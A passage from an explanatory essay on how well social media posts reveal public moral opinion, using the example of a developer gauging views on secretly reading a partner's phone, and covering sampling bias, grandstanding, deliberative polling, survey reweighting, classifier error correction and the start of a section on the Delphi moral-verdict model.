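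Later researchers may find more posts missing, as with old AITA posts. Twitter's rules allowed Burton and colleagues to publish only the identifiers of the tweets they had collected about COVID-19 and the Mueller report, not the text. If people delete their angriest tweets before another team uses those identifiers to download the collection, that team's copy will show a calmer debate than the original.

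### When the measure changes but opinion doesn't

A change in ranking can look like a change in public morality. Suppose the platform in the phone-search example first shows all posts equally often, so v is 1. Condemnation then makes up 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.8) = 43% of what people see. If a new ranking system doubles the exposure of condemning posts, the figure rises to 60%. A developer who samples from feeds will report an increase of 17 percentage points, even though nobody has changed their mind or written anything new.

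Collecting every matching post instead would avoid this jump only at first. As condemning posts get more views, they will probably get more likes, and their writers may learn to write more of them. The ranking then affects the complete collection too, perhaps months later, when the change is much harder to trace back to it.

The developer who found angrier posts in 2026 should therefore check whether the anger rose gradually or jumped when the platform changed its ranking, buttons or rules. A survey that asked the same question in both years would also help. If the survey answers stayed the same while the posts became angrier, a change in who posts or how the platform works is a better explanation than a change in public opinion. If the answers also became more condemning, opinion probably did change, but the feed may have helped change it.

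## Does moral talk match considered judgement?

Even if the phone developer could collect posts from a representative group of people, label them without error and avoid ranked feeds, the posts would only show what people say about moral questions. The developer wants to know what people would conclude about secret phone searches after thinking them over. Posts are a good guide to that only if people write what they think and their moral concerns come up in what they write.

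### How often people talk about morality

People seem to talk about morality less than they think. PsyPost's *Everyday talk contains less moral content than assumed, study finds* summarises a 2023 study by Mohammad Atari and colleagues, who asked 581 Americans how much of their daily conversation touches on morality. The average estimate was 21.5%. Trained coders then read 50,961 transcribed snippets of speech from 542 other people, whose phones had recorded them briefly at random moments. The coders found moral content in 4.7% of the snippets, a count that includes general remarks about right and wrong that fit no moral foundation. A classifier found moral content in 2.2% of 111,886 Facebook posts.

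All the participants were in the United States, and none of the samples was representative. The recordings came from four groups that happened to be available: adults on a meditation course, women with breast cancer and their partners, recently separated adults, and older people. The Facebook figure is also less reliable than the other two. The people who labelled the training posts agreed with each other about 80% of the time (0.59 on a scale calculated as 2p − 1, where p is the share of posts on which two people agree), compared with about 90% for the recordings.

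The estimates and the recordings also use different units. Participants mostly estimated what share of their conversations touch on morality, while coders judged short snippets. If a conversation is as long as five snippets, and each snippet has an independent 4.7% chance of moral content, the chance that the conversation touches on morality is 1 − 0.953⁵, or about 21%. Moral remarks probably cluster in a few conversations, which would lower this figure, so people may well overestimate how much they moralise, but by less than the difference between 21.5% and 4.7% suggests.

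A low rate of moral talk doesn't show that people care little about morality. Atari told PsyPost that people might still think about moral issues they don't discuss. People also have little reason to discuss what everyone around them accepts. Couples who leave each other's phones alone, for example, have little reason to talk about it.

People also seem to encounter moral events more often than they talk about them. In 2014, Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues asked people repeatedly over several days whether they had recently done, experienced, witnessed or heard about something moral or immoral. People said they had 28.9% of the time, although the questions may have made them notice more. If the developer finds few posts about phone privacy, people may be indifferent to it, agree about it or be embarrassed by it, and the developer can't tell which from the number of posts.

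### Do people's words reveal their concerns?

A more direct test is to compare people's posts with their own private answers. Kennedy, Atari and colleagues (2021), in *Moral concerns are differentially observable in language*, paired 107,798 Facebook updates from 2,691 people with the same people's scores on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Its 30 questions include how relevant it is to a moral decision whether someone suffered emotionally. The researchers tried nine ways of turning a person's updates into numbers, from counting dictionary words to averaging vectors from the language model BERT, and used each to predict the person's scores. They measured success by the share of variance explained:

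R² = 1 − Σᵢ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is a person's score, ŷᵢ is the prediction, and ȳ is the average score. An R² of 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone, and 1 is perfect. The researchers tested each model on people it had not been trained on.

| Concern | Counting words from the original moral dictionary | Best method based on a moral dictionary | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
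| Purity | 2.2% | 10.1% | 20.9% |
| Authority | 1.6% | 8.0% | 18.8% |
| Loyalty | 1.3% | 6.1% | 11.7% |
| Care | 1.0% | 4.8% | 8.8% |
| Fairness | 0.3% | 0.9% | 3.2% |

Even the best of these results leaves a lot of uncertainty about an individual. For purity, BERT's typical error is about 11% smaller than the error from guessing the average for everyone, and for fairness it is less than 2% smaller.

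Some of the weakness could come from the questionnaire, because a person's answers to related questions vary for reasons unrelated to the concern being measured. Its reliability was 0.64 for fairness and 0.87 for purity. Dividing R² by reliability gives a rough estimate that the posts would predict 5% of the variation in a perfectly measured concern for fairness and 24% for purity. Noise in the answers therefore explains little of the difference between fairness and purity. The amount of text may matter more, since participants had written only 1,158 words each on average. They were also volunteers from a website about moral psychology, mostly from Western countries, and might have been unusually willing to share their views.

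The study's general language measures usually predicted people's concerns better than the moral dictionaries did. People who scored high on purity posted prayers and biblical quotations, those high on loyalty posted about team sports, and those high on authority wrote more about family and social life. A model that predicts a high purity score from a prayer may be detecting only that the writer goes to church, and not their views on divorce or phone searches.

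Fairness poses the biggest problem for methods that count moral language. In Facebook posts that Atari and colleagues took from the same pool of volunteers, their classifier found that fairness accounted for 47.5% of the moral content. Although fairness came up most often, people's posts predicted their concern for it less well than their other moral concerns. One likely reason is that almost everyone appeals to fairness when they complain, including people who give it relatively little weight.

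A Japanese study had much more text per person but also found a weak link. Matsuo, Du and Sasahara (2021), in *Appraisal of the Fairness Moral Foundation Predicts the Language Use*, collected an average of about 4,100 tweets from each of 304 people. Questionnaire scores explained 8% to 11% of the variation in how often people used words from the Japanese moral dictionary. People who cared more about fairness used more words from all five foundations. Concern for authority had almost no correlation with the use of authority words (−0.02). The most common authority words included "control" and "defiant", which critics of authority have as much reason to use as supporters do. The study was exploratory, and people's scores for different foundations overlapped heavily, so its estimates for each foundation are uncertain.

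### What political language adds

People's posts may reveal which political side they are on even if they don't reveal much about their individual concerns. Sterling and Jost (2017), in *Moral Discourse in the Twitterverse*, analysed 11 million tweets from nearly 25,000 US residents. Liberals more often expressed concerns about fairness, and conservatives about loyalty, authority and purity, as moral foundations theory predicts.

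The pattern depended on political sophistication, roughly how well someone understands politics. Liberals and conservatives differed more in their language about loyalty and authority among more sophisticated users. Liberals used more language about harm among the less sophisticated, but conservatives used more among the most sophisticated. Sampling mainly people who follow politics closely would therefore change the conclusion about which side talks more about harm.

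These differences may partly reflect how well people know their party's vocabulary. Someone who follows politics closely has had more chances to learn their side's moral words, and may repeat them without caring more about the values behind them. Sterling and Jost also examined 59,000 tweets from 388 members of Congress, who presumably know this vocabulary very well. Liberal members used more words about loyalty and purity than conservative members, contrary to the theory. The researchers suggest that the two sides use similar words to emphasise different policy priorities.

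The link between ideology and moral words may also be much weaker than early research suggested. In *Do liberals and conservatives use different moral languages*, Frimer (2019) repeated an influential comparison of liberal and conservative sermons and extended it to politics, the media and organisations. The expected differences appeared only 30% of the time, and on average they were 38 times smaller than in the original study.

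### Stances are easier to recover than doubts

Posts are more informative about people's positions on specific issues. Joseph and colleagues compared 1,372 tweets with survey answers from the 1,129 people who wrote them. When annotators read a tweet as supporting Trump, or as opposing masks, vaccines or lockdowns, the writer's survey answers matched more than 90% of the time, excluding people whose survey answers were neutral.

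But the annotators almost never identified the neutral people, not all of whom were undecided. For lockdowns, the neutral category included the 37% of respondents whose average answer fell between strong approval and strong disapproval. For vaccines, it included people who were "somewhat likely" to get one. Someone with mild or mixed views can easily write a tweet that sounds committed, and a reader who sees only that tweet can't tell that the writer's views are mild or mixed.

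Joseph and colleagues trace the mismatches between tweets and survey answers to three causes, without assuming that the survey is correct: people changed their minds between tweeting and answering, the tweets and questions measured different things, and both respondents and annotators made errors. For example, the survey counted people as being against masks if they thought masks were ineffective, even if they wore one to reassure others.

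In Pew's survey, 49% of American adults said that secretly looking through a partner's phone was "rarely" or "sometimes" acceptable. If these people's posts sound as committed as those tweets did, the phone developer will see two opposing camps, even though about half the public thinks it depends on the situation.

### Why people say something other than what they think

Some people talk about morality to look good. According to *WTF?! Covid-19, indignation, and the internet*, the philosophers Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke call this moral grandstanding and define it as a contribution to moral discourse that aims to convince others that one is "morally respectable". They also describe how it can escalate. One commenter says that a woman who read her boyfriend's texts should apologise, the next says he should leave her, and a third says she belongs in court. If each is trying to seem more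 concerned than the last, the thread becomes harsher even though nobody's opinion of the act has changed.

Tosi and Warmke later worked with psychologists to look for evidence of the motive in six studies, including large surveys of American adults, published as *Moral grandstanding in public discourse* (Grubbs, Warmke and colleagues, 2019). People who reported a stronger motive to gain status through moral talk also reported more status-seeking traits and more conflict with others over moral and political issues. This is good evidence that some people talk about morality partly for status, but it doesn't show what share of moral posts they write. Self-reports could also miss the people who care most about appearing virtuous, since admitting the motive would make them look bad.

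Tosi and Warmke condemn grandstanding as self-promotion, but the philosopher Neil Levy defends signalling of this kind. He argues that people who show how confident they are in a moral claim, and how many of them accept it, give others evidence about whether it is true. Even on Tosi and Warmke's account, someone can grandstand by stating a view they sincerely hold. The motive is therefore a reason to distrust a post's intensity more than its position.

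Condemning others can also show that a person is trustworthy. Jillian Jordan and colleagues tested this in 2016 with an economic game. Participants could pay to punish someone who had behaved selfishly towards another person, and another player then decided how much money to entrust to them. Punishers received more trust and returned more of the money, so punishing was a partly reliable sign of trustworthiness. When participants could show good character by sharing money instead, they punished less.

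How much people condemn others may therefore depend on what other ways they have to show good character. On a forum, where nobody can see how a commenter treats a partner, condemning a stranger who snoops may be the easiest way to seem faithful, even without likes as a reward for outrage. But posting takes almost no effort, whereas the players paid to punish, so condemnation online may be a less reliable signal than punishment was in the game.

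People may also misrepresent their wants or opinions because of social pressure, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. Each person who does this makes the apparent majority larger, which increases the pressure on everyone else. In a 2020 study, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found a clear case in Saudi Arabia. Most of the young married men they surveyed privately supported letting women work outside the home, but most also underestimated how many other men agreed. When the researchers corrected this mistake, more of the men signed their wives up for a job-matching service.

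A researcher who relied on these men's public statements could have seriously underestimated support for women working. But fear of disagreement doesn't silence everyone. In 2018, Jörg Matthes and colleagues reviewed 66 studies of the spiral of silence, the theory that people who feel outnumbered stop speaking. They found a correlation of only about 0.10 between believing that others agree and being willing to speak. Members of political subreddits who felt outnumbered stayed silent much of the time, but people who feel supported often have nothing to say either.

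An audience can also change the judgement people give when they do speak. Sarah Rom and Paul Conway (2018) used dilemmas in which harming one person would prevent greater harm to others. Refusing to cause harm tends to make people seem warm, while accepting it tends to make them seem competent. Across seven studies, participants correctly anticipated these impressions and shifted their answers towards whichever trait the situation favoured, but only when their answers were public. Someone might likewise tell a forum that reading a partner's messages is always a betrayal, but privately think that a wife who has been lied to is entitled to look. The dilemmas were hypothetical, so the shift could be much larger or smaller in a discussion of a real couple.

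People can signal a moral view and sincerely hold it. *Green and Generous* (2026) distinguishes grandstanding from virtue signalling, which can simply mean publicly showing commitment to certain values. A woman who posts that she would never read her husband's texts may believe it, live by it and want her friends to admire her for it. Reputation can even affect anger that people don't show to anyone. In anonymous experiments by Jordan and David Rand, participants reported more outrage at selfish behaviour when they had no chance to show their own generosity by sharing. They were presumably not lying about their outrage. A researcher can test whether the same person gives the same answer when nobody else will see it, instead of trying to decide whether a writer is sincere.

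### What makes a judgement considered

A private answer can still be hasty or badly informed. John Rawls set out stricter requirements in a 1951 paper, *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*. He wanted judges of at least average intelligence who know the relevant facts about the world, weigh reasons with an open mind, try to allow for their own prejudices, and can appreciate other people's interests. He then added conditions for the judgement itself:

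- The judge will not be punished for it and does not stand to gain from it.
- It concerns a real conflict of interests.
- It follows a careful inquiry into the facts, in which everyone involved has had a fair chance to state their side.
- The judge feels certain of it.
- It is stable, in that other competent judges reach the same judgement about similar cases at other times and places.
- It is intuitive, which for Rawls means that the judge has not reached it by consciously applying a moral principle.

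In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls gave a shorter account. He set aside judgements that people make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain, because these conditions tend to distort moral thinking. He also no longer treated the remaining judgements as fixed. In a process he called reflective equilibrium, people look for principles that fit their considered judgements and revise one or the other when they conflict. For example, someone who thinks secret phone searches are always wrong, but also that liars lose some claim to privacy, would have to give up or qualify one of these views.

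Sources fail these tests in different ways. A man who has just learned that his girlfriend read his messages is upset and has a stake in what others conclude. An AITA commenter is usually calmer and has little to gain except votes, but hears only one side. A survey respondent has no audience and no stake, but may answer in seconds without considering any particular case. These failures don't prove that their judgements are mistaken, since an injured person may notice a wrong that a calm bystander overlooks.

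Certainty is a questionable requirement for measuring public opinion. Many people become less certain about phone searches as they consider more cases, so keeping only confident judgements could exclude some of the people who have thought hardest. Rawls sought principles that would explain the judgements of competent people, not an estimate of what percentage of the public holds a view.

### What changes when people deliberate

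Deliberative polling, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, comes closer to measuring the public's considered judgements. Researchers survey a random sample and invite the respondents to meet. Participants receive balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small moderated groups, and question experts who disagree with one another. They then answer the same questions again in private. The results are meant to show what the public would think if it had a good opportunity to consider the issues.

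In September 2019, Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 registered voters to Texas for a long weekend called America in One Room. The participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. A comparison group of 844 people answered the same questions before and after the event without attending. The estimated effect on support for a proposal is

effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

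where A₀ and A₁ are the participants' average support before and after the event, and C₀ and C₁ are the comparison group's. If support falls from 60% to 40% among participants and from 60% to 57% in the comparison group, the estimated effect is −17 percentage points. The subtraction removes changes that would have happened anyway, such as those caused by the news.

Some of the changes were large. Among Republican participants, support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the country legally fell from about eight in ten to four in ten. Among Democrats, support for giving every child a government bond fell from about six in ten to two in ten. The comparison group changed much less. Members of each party also rated the other party roughly 13 points warmer on a 100-point scale.

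These results suggest that many ordinary survey answers aren't considered judgements. If a weekend of discussion can halve support for a policy, a researcher who accurately predicted people's original answers from their posts still wouldn't know what they think on reflection. The event is weaker evidence about moral views, because a voter may drop the bond proposal after hearing what it costs while caring about poor children as much as before. Such facts probably matter less to whether one may read a partner's messages, so opinions on that question might change less.

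The participants had also agreed to spend several days discussing politics with strangers, so they may have been more open to persuasion than most people. And researchers can't tell from the comparison group which part of the event changed the participants' minds. To find out, they could give some people only the briefing materials and others only the discussions.

### The case for unprompted talk

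Unlike ordinary posts, questionnaires and deliberative polls are limited by what somebody decided beforehand to ask. A panel convened to discuss phone searches might receive good materials on trust and privacy, yet never hear about the man who demands his wife's password to control whom she sees. Posts by women in this position could alert the organisers to the problem. Yudkin and colleagues similarly found their types of dilemma by reading what people had posted. The weak results for dictionaries in Kennedy and colleagues' study also partly support reading posts, since people's concerns were more visible in their ordinary language than in their use of explicitly moral words.

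Deliberation has social pressures too. Participants speak in front of strangers, so they may choose positions that make them look kind or clever, as Rom and Conway's participants did. Educated and confident people may do most of the talking, and the organisers decide what counts as a balanced mix of experts.

Discussion can also make people more extreme. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie (2007) had residents of a liberal city and a conservative city in Colorado discuss same-sex civil unions, affirmative action and a climate treaty in small groups, with each city's residents kept separate. Afterwards the liberal groups were generally more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative, even in members' anonymous answers. In America in One Room, where the groups were politically mixed, the parties moved closer together on many issues.

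Defenders of deliberative polling reply that it uses mixed groups, moderators and private final answers to prevent this. That is a good reason to prefer it to an unstructured discussion among people who already agree. But if people's conclusions depend on who else takes part, agreement at the end of a weekend doesn't by itself show that their judgements have improved. This also matters for proposals to use deliberation to choose an AI system's values. A participant's new view is more likely to be a considered judgement if they still hold it months later, back among their own friends, and can explain the strongest reason against it.

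## Which biases can be corrected?

Researchers can correct an error if they have outside information about its size. A census shows how many older people a sample is missing, and human readers can check a classifier's labels. No comparable source shows what people who never post think about phone searches, so their absence from the developer's data is much harder to correct.

### Reweighting unequal groups

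Post-stratification corrects for groups that post too much or too little for their size. The researcher divides the population into groups, called cells, estimates opinion within each cell, and averages the estimates according to how many people each cell contains:

estimate = Σⱼ Nⱼŷⱼ / Σⱼ Nⱼ

where Nⱼ is the number of people in cell j of the population, and ŷⱼ is the estimated share of them who hold the view.

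Suppose under-35s are 70% of posters but 30% of the population. Among posters, 80% of under-35s and 40% of older people approve of searching a partner's phone after catching them in a lie. The raw approval rate is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 68%. Reweighting by age to match the population gives 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 52%.

This correction assumes that, within each age group, people who post have the same views as people who don't. If young posters are typical of their age but only 30% of all older people approve, the true figure is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 45%. Weighting posters by age cannot reveal this, because the weights only change how much each poster counts.

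Smaller cells make the assumption more plausible. Religious women over 60 who post probably resemble other religious women over 60 more closely than they resemble older people in general. But many small cells will contain only a few posters, or none. Multilevel regression therefore estimates each cell partly from its own posters and partly from similar cells. The fewer posters a cell contains, the more its estimate depends on the similar cells.

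*Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known success of this method, a poll on the Xbox gaming platform during the last 45 days of the 2012 American presidential campaign. The poll collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people, of whom 93% were men and 65% were aged 18 to 29, compared with 47% and 19% of the electorate. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney.

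Wang and colleagues divided voters into 176,256 cells by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and vote in 2008. Using multilevel regression and post-stratification, they estimated Barack Obama's share of the two-party vote to within 0.6 percentage points on the day before the election. The average error for individual states was 2.5 points.

The researchers also tried a simpler correction called raking, which adjusts the weights until the total for each trait matches the population. *High-Frequency Polling with Non-Representative Data*, a later summary by Gelman, Goel and colleagues, reports that raking removed the apparent Romney landslide but seemed to consistently overestimate Obama's support.

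The phone developer would struggle to repeat this success. The Xbox respondents answered a direct question and stated their age, sex and politics. They also reported their 2008 vote, a very good predictor of their vote in 2012. A comparable predictor for phone searches might be whether someone's partner has ever cheated on them, but no census records how many people this has happened to.

Even standard traits can cause problems, because the method requires the number of people with each combination of them. A census might report that half of a town's residents are women and a fifth are over 65, but not how many are women over 65. Women over 65 could then make up anywhere from 0% to 20% of residents. Researchers usually fill this gap with an assumption. *Bounding MrP* (Marbach, 2026) instead calculates the highest and lowest estimates of opinion that are consistent with the published totals.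 A wide range would show the developer that the result depends heavily on the assumption.

### Guessing who the writers are

Reweighting posts is harder than reweighting a poll because most writers don't state their age or sex. Users on AITA often state them, but Hou and colleagues could determine both for only 105,376 of about 2.4 million users. Their pattern-matching program classified the writer of "I'm 24" as a 24-year-old male because it took the "m" in "I'm" to mean male, and their language model sometimes labelled a writer who mentioned "my husband" as a man.

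Such mistakes weaken the correction even if they are random. In the example above, suppose software assigns 20% of each age group to the other. The group it labels as older includes many young people, so its approval rate is 55% instead of 40%. Approval in the group labelled young is 76%. Reweighting these figures gives 61%, which removes less than half of the difference between 68% and 52%.

Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues (2019), in *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media*, tested reweighting on 6.06 million Twitter users in 2,041 American counties. They inferred each user's age, gender, income and education from their language, then used the tweets to predict each county's heart disease deaths, suicides, self-rated health and life satisfaction. Without reweighting, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.64 with the true figures. Reweighting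 by age reduced this to 0.49, and raking on all four traits to 0.54. Only reweighting by education produced a clear improvement, to 0.65.

Giorgi and colleagues blame two problems. First, the software's guesses about users' ages and incomes clustered too close to an average. It put the typical Twitter user's age at 22, when survey data suggested about 29, so the few users who seemed old received very large weights. Second, some counties had only about 100 users, too few to divide into many groups. The researchers spread out the guesses to match the known ages and incomes of Twitter users, merged small groups and moderated the extreme weights. With these changes, the share of variation in life satisfaction that the tweets explained rose by 53%, from roughly 0.20 to 0.30.

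Reweighting on inferred traits can work with fewer adjustments. *Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data* (2019) found that using inferred age and gender notably improved estimates of population size, but it did not estimate people's opinions.

Better models could reduce the guesswork. *PoSSUM* (Cerina, 2025) used GPT-4o to read the profiles and posts of about 1,050 X users in October 2024 and infer their demographic traits, their 2020 vote and their current preference. After multilevel regression and post-stratification, the estimates had the right presidential winner in 50 of 51 contests (the states and Washington, D.C.), compared with the 45 that copying the 2020 results would have got right. Only 61% of the actual margins fell within the poll's 90% intervals, so the intervals understated the error. Cerina also used each state's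 past results to improve the estimates, and no such record exists for opinions about phones.

### Correcting a classifier's count

A classifier's errors are easier to correct than a biased sample, because the developer has the posts and can check them. If a classifier has a known sensitivity and specificity, the share of posts it flags is

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

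The first product is the posts it flags correctly, and the second is the false alarms. Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. It is the same correction described earlier for AI detectors, written with specificity instead of the false-positive rate.

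The classifier in the example flagged 6.65% of posts as moral. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, the formula gives 0.0165 / 0.75 = 2.2%, which is the true rate in that example. If the specificity is really 94%, the same 6.65% gives 0.0065 / 0.74 = 0.9%. At 93%, it gives an impossible rate of −0.5%. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains that the estimate turns negative whenever the observed rate is lower than the false-positive rate.

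The developer therefore has to know the specificity very precisely. If people label 400 posts as non-moral and the classifier leaves 95% of them unflagged, the 95% confidence interval for its specificity is about 93% to 97%. The corrected rate could be anything from zero to almost 5%. Narrowing the interval to half a percentage point either way would take about 7,300 non-moral posts.

The error rates also have to be measured on posts like those being studied. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* calls for unbiased estimates of accuracy for the application at hand. A specificity measured on tweets about the Baltimore protests may be wrong for posts about boyfriends. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) adds that errors may be more common in the posts that reach the most people.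 If so, a correction based on a convenient set of test posts would give a wrong estimate of what readers see.

The formula also uses one pair of error rates for everyone, which can create false differences between groups. Suppose half of men's posts and half of women's condemn phone searches. The classifier's specificity is 90% for both groups, but its sensitivity is 90% for women and 70% for men, perhaps because men use more sarcasm. It will flag 50% of women's posts and 40% of men's, so the developer would report a ten-point gap that doesn't exist, even though the classifier is right 85% of the time.

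### Combining machine labels with human ones

A more reliable approach is to have people label a random sample of the developer's own posts and measure how far the classifier's total is from theirs. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this formula for an average:

estimate = (1/N) Σᵢ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σⱼ [f(Xⱼ) − Yⱼ]

The first part is the classifier's average label over all N unlabelled posts. The second part, called the rectifier, is the classifier's average error on the n posts that people labelled, where f(Xⱼ) is the classifier's label and Yⱼ is the human one.

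For example, suppose a classifier labels 60% of a million posts as condemning secret searches. In a random sample of 500 posts, the classifier labels 61% that way and people label 52%. The rectifier is the 9-point difference, so the corrected estimate is 51%. The method works without assumptions about the classifier's accuracy. But both sets of posts have to come from the same source, so hand-labelled AITA comments can't be used to measure a classifier's errors on X.

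The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(σ²(f − Y) / n + σ²(f) / N)

where σ²(f − Y) is the variance of the classifier's errors and σ²(f) is the variance of its labels. If the classifier disagrees with people on 15% of the 500 posts, the margin is about 3.3 points. It would be 4.4 points if the developer used the 500 human labels alone.

When a category is rare, adding the classifier can make the estimate less precise. Suppose people label 2,000 random posts from the collection where 2.2% have moral content. Their labels alone give a margin of error of 0.64 percentage points. Adding the classifier with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity raises this to 1.0 points, because its false alarms vary more than the moral content it is measuring. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by choosing how much weight to give the machine labels. In this example the best weight is about a quarter, which lowers the margin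 to 0.58 points. A million machine labels would then improve the estimate only as much as about 490 extra human labels.

Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) present in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, uses the same idea to study how labels relate to other facts, such as the writer's sex. It gives every post a corrected label:

Ỹ = g + (R / π)(Y − g)

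where g is a model's prediction from the machine label and other information, R is 1 if a person labelled the post and 0 if not, and π is the probability of choosing that post for human labelling.

Suppose people label one post in 100, so π is 0.01. A post with a prediction of 0.8 keeps that value if nobody labels it, but if a person labels it 0, its corrected value is 0.8 + 100 × (0 − 0.8) = −79.2. This value makes no sense as a label for one post because the correction also stands in for the errors on about 99 similar posts that nobody checked. Averages of the corrected values are unbiased even if the model is badly biased.

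The probabilities don't have to be equal, as long as the researcher knows them and none is zero. To find more examples of a rare category, the developer could have people label one in 100 of the flagged posts and one in 1,000 of the others. The method wouldn't work if the developer chose whichever posts looked interesting, because nobody would know the probabilities.

Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets. The table shows three of them. For each, they estimated how common a category was from about 500 texts, 100 of which had human labels. Typical error is the root mean squared error, in percentage points.

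| Task | Accuracy of the language model | Typical error, machine labels only | Typical error, human labels only | Typical error, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70.3% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 56.6% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

For emotion, the machine labels alone had the smallest typical error, but their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time. The combined method's intervals contained it 94% of the time. For toxicity, the language model was so inaccurate that adding its labels to the human labels hardly helped.

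### When the human labellers disagree

Both methods move the machine's total towards the one that people would have reached by labelling everything. If people disagree, there is no single such total, and the corrected figure can depend on whose labels are used. In *AraCrypto-ML* (2026), a study of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, a model labelled 23.3% of the posts as educational. The Rogan–Gladen correction changed this to 19.5% using the study's agreed labels, 12.7% using one annotator's labels and 24.0% using the other's.

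More labels would make each of those figures more precise but would not bring them closer together. Averaging across annotators gives a single number, but any error they share remains.

How much annotators disagree depends on the question. In the study by Dobrinoiu and colleagues, the same annotators barely agreed on values but agreed much better on topics (0.51, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The phone developer should therefore prefer questions that annotators answer alike, such as whether a writer supports reading a partner's texts after a lie. If the developer needs to know about values, reporting a separate estimate for each group of annotators would be more honest than reporting a single corrected figure with a narrow margin of error.

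### Checking posts against surveys

Even perfect labels and weights wouldn't show whether people post what they privately think. Researchers can test this by surveying people and collecting their posts with consent. The income model that Giorgi and colleagues used came from such a study, in which 2,623 people reported their income and shared their social media posts. Income predicted from the posts correlated with reported income at 0.41. Kennedy and colleagues did the same with moral concerns, and Joseph and colleagues with political stances.

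If the survey starts from a random sample, it can also correct the error that remains after reweighting, because older people who never post would answer too. The developer would find that 30% of all older people approve, compared with 40% of older posters. Some respondents will refuse to share their accounts, but the developer can compare their survey answers with those of people who share theirs.

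Linking survey answers to social media posts requires a large survey. Joseph and colleagues found that only about 12% of the people whose Twitter accounts they collected had tweeted about masks, even during a pandemic. If the same share of people posted about partners' phones, a survey of 2,000 people would include about 240 who had done so, and even fewer who agreed to share their posts.

An easier check is to compare regional averages, which doesn't require linking any individual's records. Giorgi and colleagues did this with life satisfaction, and Borenstein and colleagues did it with values. But a match can mislead if people in a region mention a value mainly to criticise it, as may have happened with tradition on Reddit.

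### Using posts to design a survey

The developer could also use posts to decide what to ask a random sample, instead of trying to estimate percentages from them. Yudkin and colleagues did something similar when they checked AITA's types of dilemma against a census-matched sample.

Suppose five circumstances keep coming up in the posts: a previous lie, fear of violence, children in the home, a shared password and a partner who demands to see everything. The developer can write a short story about a phone search in which each of these is present or absent, which makes 32 versions. If 1,500 people each judge four random versions, each circumstance will be present in about 3,000 of the 6,000 judgements. The developer can then estimate how much a previous lie changes approval to within about 2.5 percentage points. The margin of error will be slightly wider than that because one person's answers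 tend to be similar.

This design separates circumstances that occur together in real posts. Someone who searches a phone after a lie may also have children and a shared password, so even a million stories might not show which of these made readers more lenient. The survey should still include an open question to find circumstances that people don't write about in posts.

Researchers can also ask people to choose and explain themselves in the same survey. In one such survey, residents of the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân divided votes among energy policy options and wrote reasons for their choices. The comments that Dobrinoiu and colleagues labelled come from this survey, and Enrico Liscio and colleagues have used it to estimate which values matter most to each resident. A vote for solar panels might suggest concern for the environment, but if the resident writes "my bills are too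 high", the reason suggests concern about cost. When choices and reasons conflict, Liscio and colleagues give priority to the reasons, because they expect people who have thought about their values to mention them when explaining a choice.

It is sensible to consider people's reasons as well as their choices, since people can choose the same option for very different reasons. But someone still has to interpret which values those reasons express. Asking respondents to confirm which value they had in mind would remove some of the guesswork, but it could also suggest values they hadn't considered.

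The table lists the main errors in the developer's data, with the best available remedy for each.

| Error | Remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Some groups post more than others | Post-stratification, with multilevel regression for small cells | Differences between posters and non-posters in the same group |
| Writers don't state their age, sex or location | Infer these traits and adjust the guesses to known totals | Wrong guesses, which weaken the reweighting |
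| A few people write most of the posts | Count people instead of posts | Uncertainty about people who write little |
| The classifier flags too many or too few posts | Correct the rate using sensitivity and specificity | Uncertain error rates, especially for rare categories |
| The classifier makes more errors for some groups | Design-based supervised learning with a random human sample | Disagreements and shared mistakes among the human labellers |
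| Ranking and moderation change what is visible | Collect every matching post and repeat a survey over time | Deleted posts, and habits that writers learned from the platform |
| People post something other than what they think | Link posts to survey answers with consent | People who refuse, and hasty survey answers |
| Posts don't show how many people hold a view | Find the issues in posts, then survey a random sample | Non-response, question wording, and issues that nobody posts about |

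## What happened when AI systems learned from these sources?

Some researchers have used forum posts to train models to give moral verdicts, and others have used forum upvotes to teach models which answers people prefer. More recently, researchers have tested general chatbots on AITA posts and tried to steer them towards the range of views found there.

### Training a model to give verdicts

The best-known model of this kind is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. A user typed in a situation, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", and Delphi answered with a short verdict, in this case "it's bad". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million examples of moral judgements, which they call the Commonsense Norm Bank (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). Some of the situations came from forums, but paid crowdworkers supplied the judgements.

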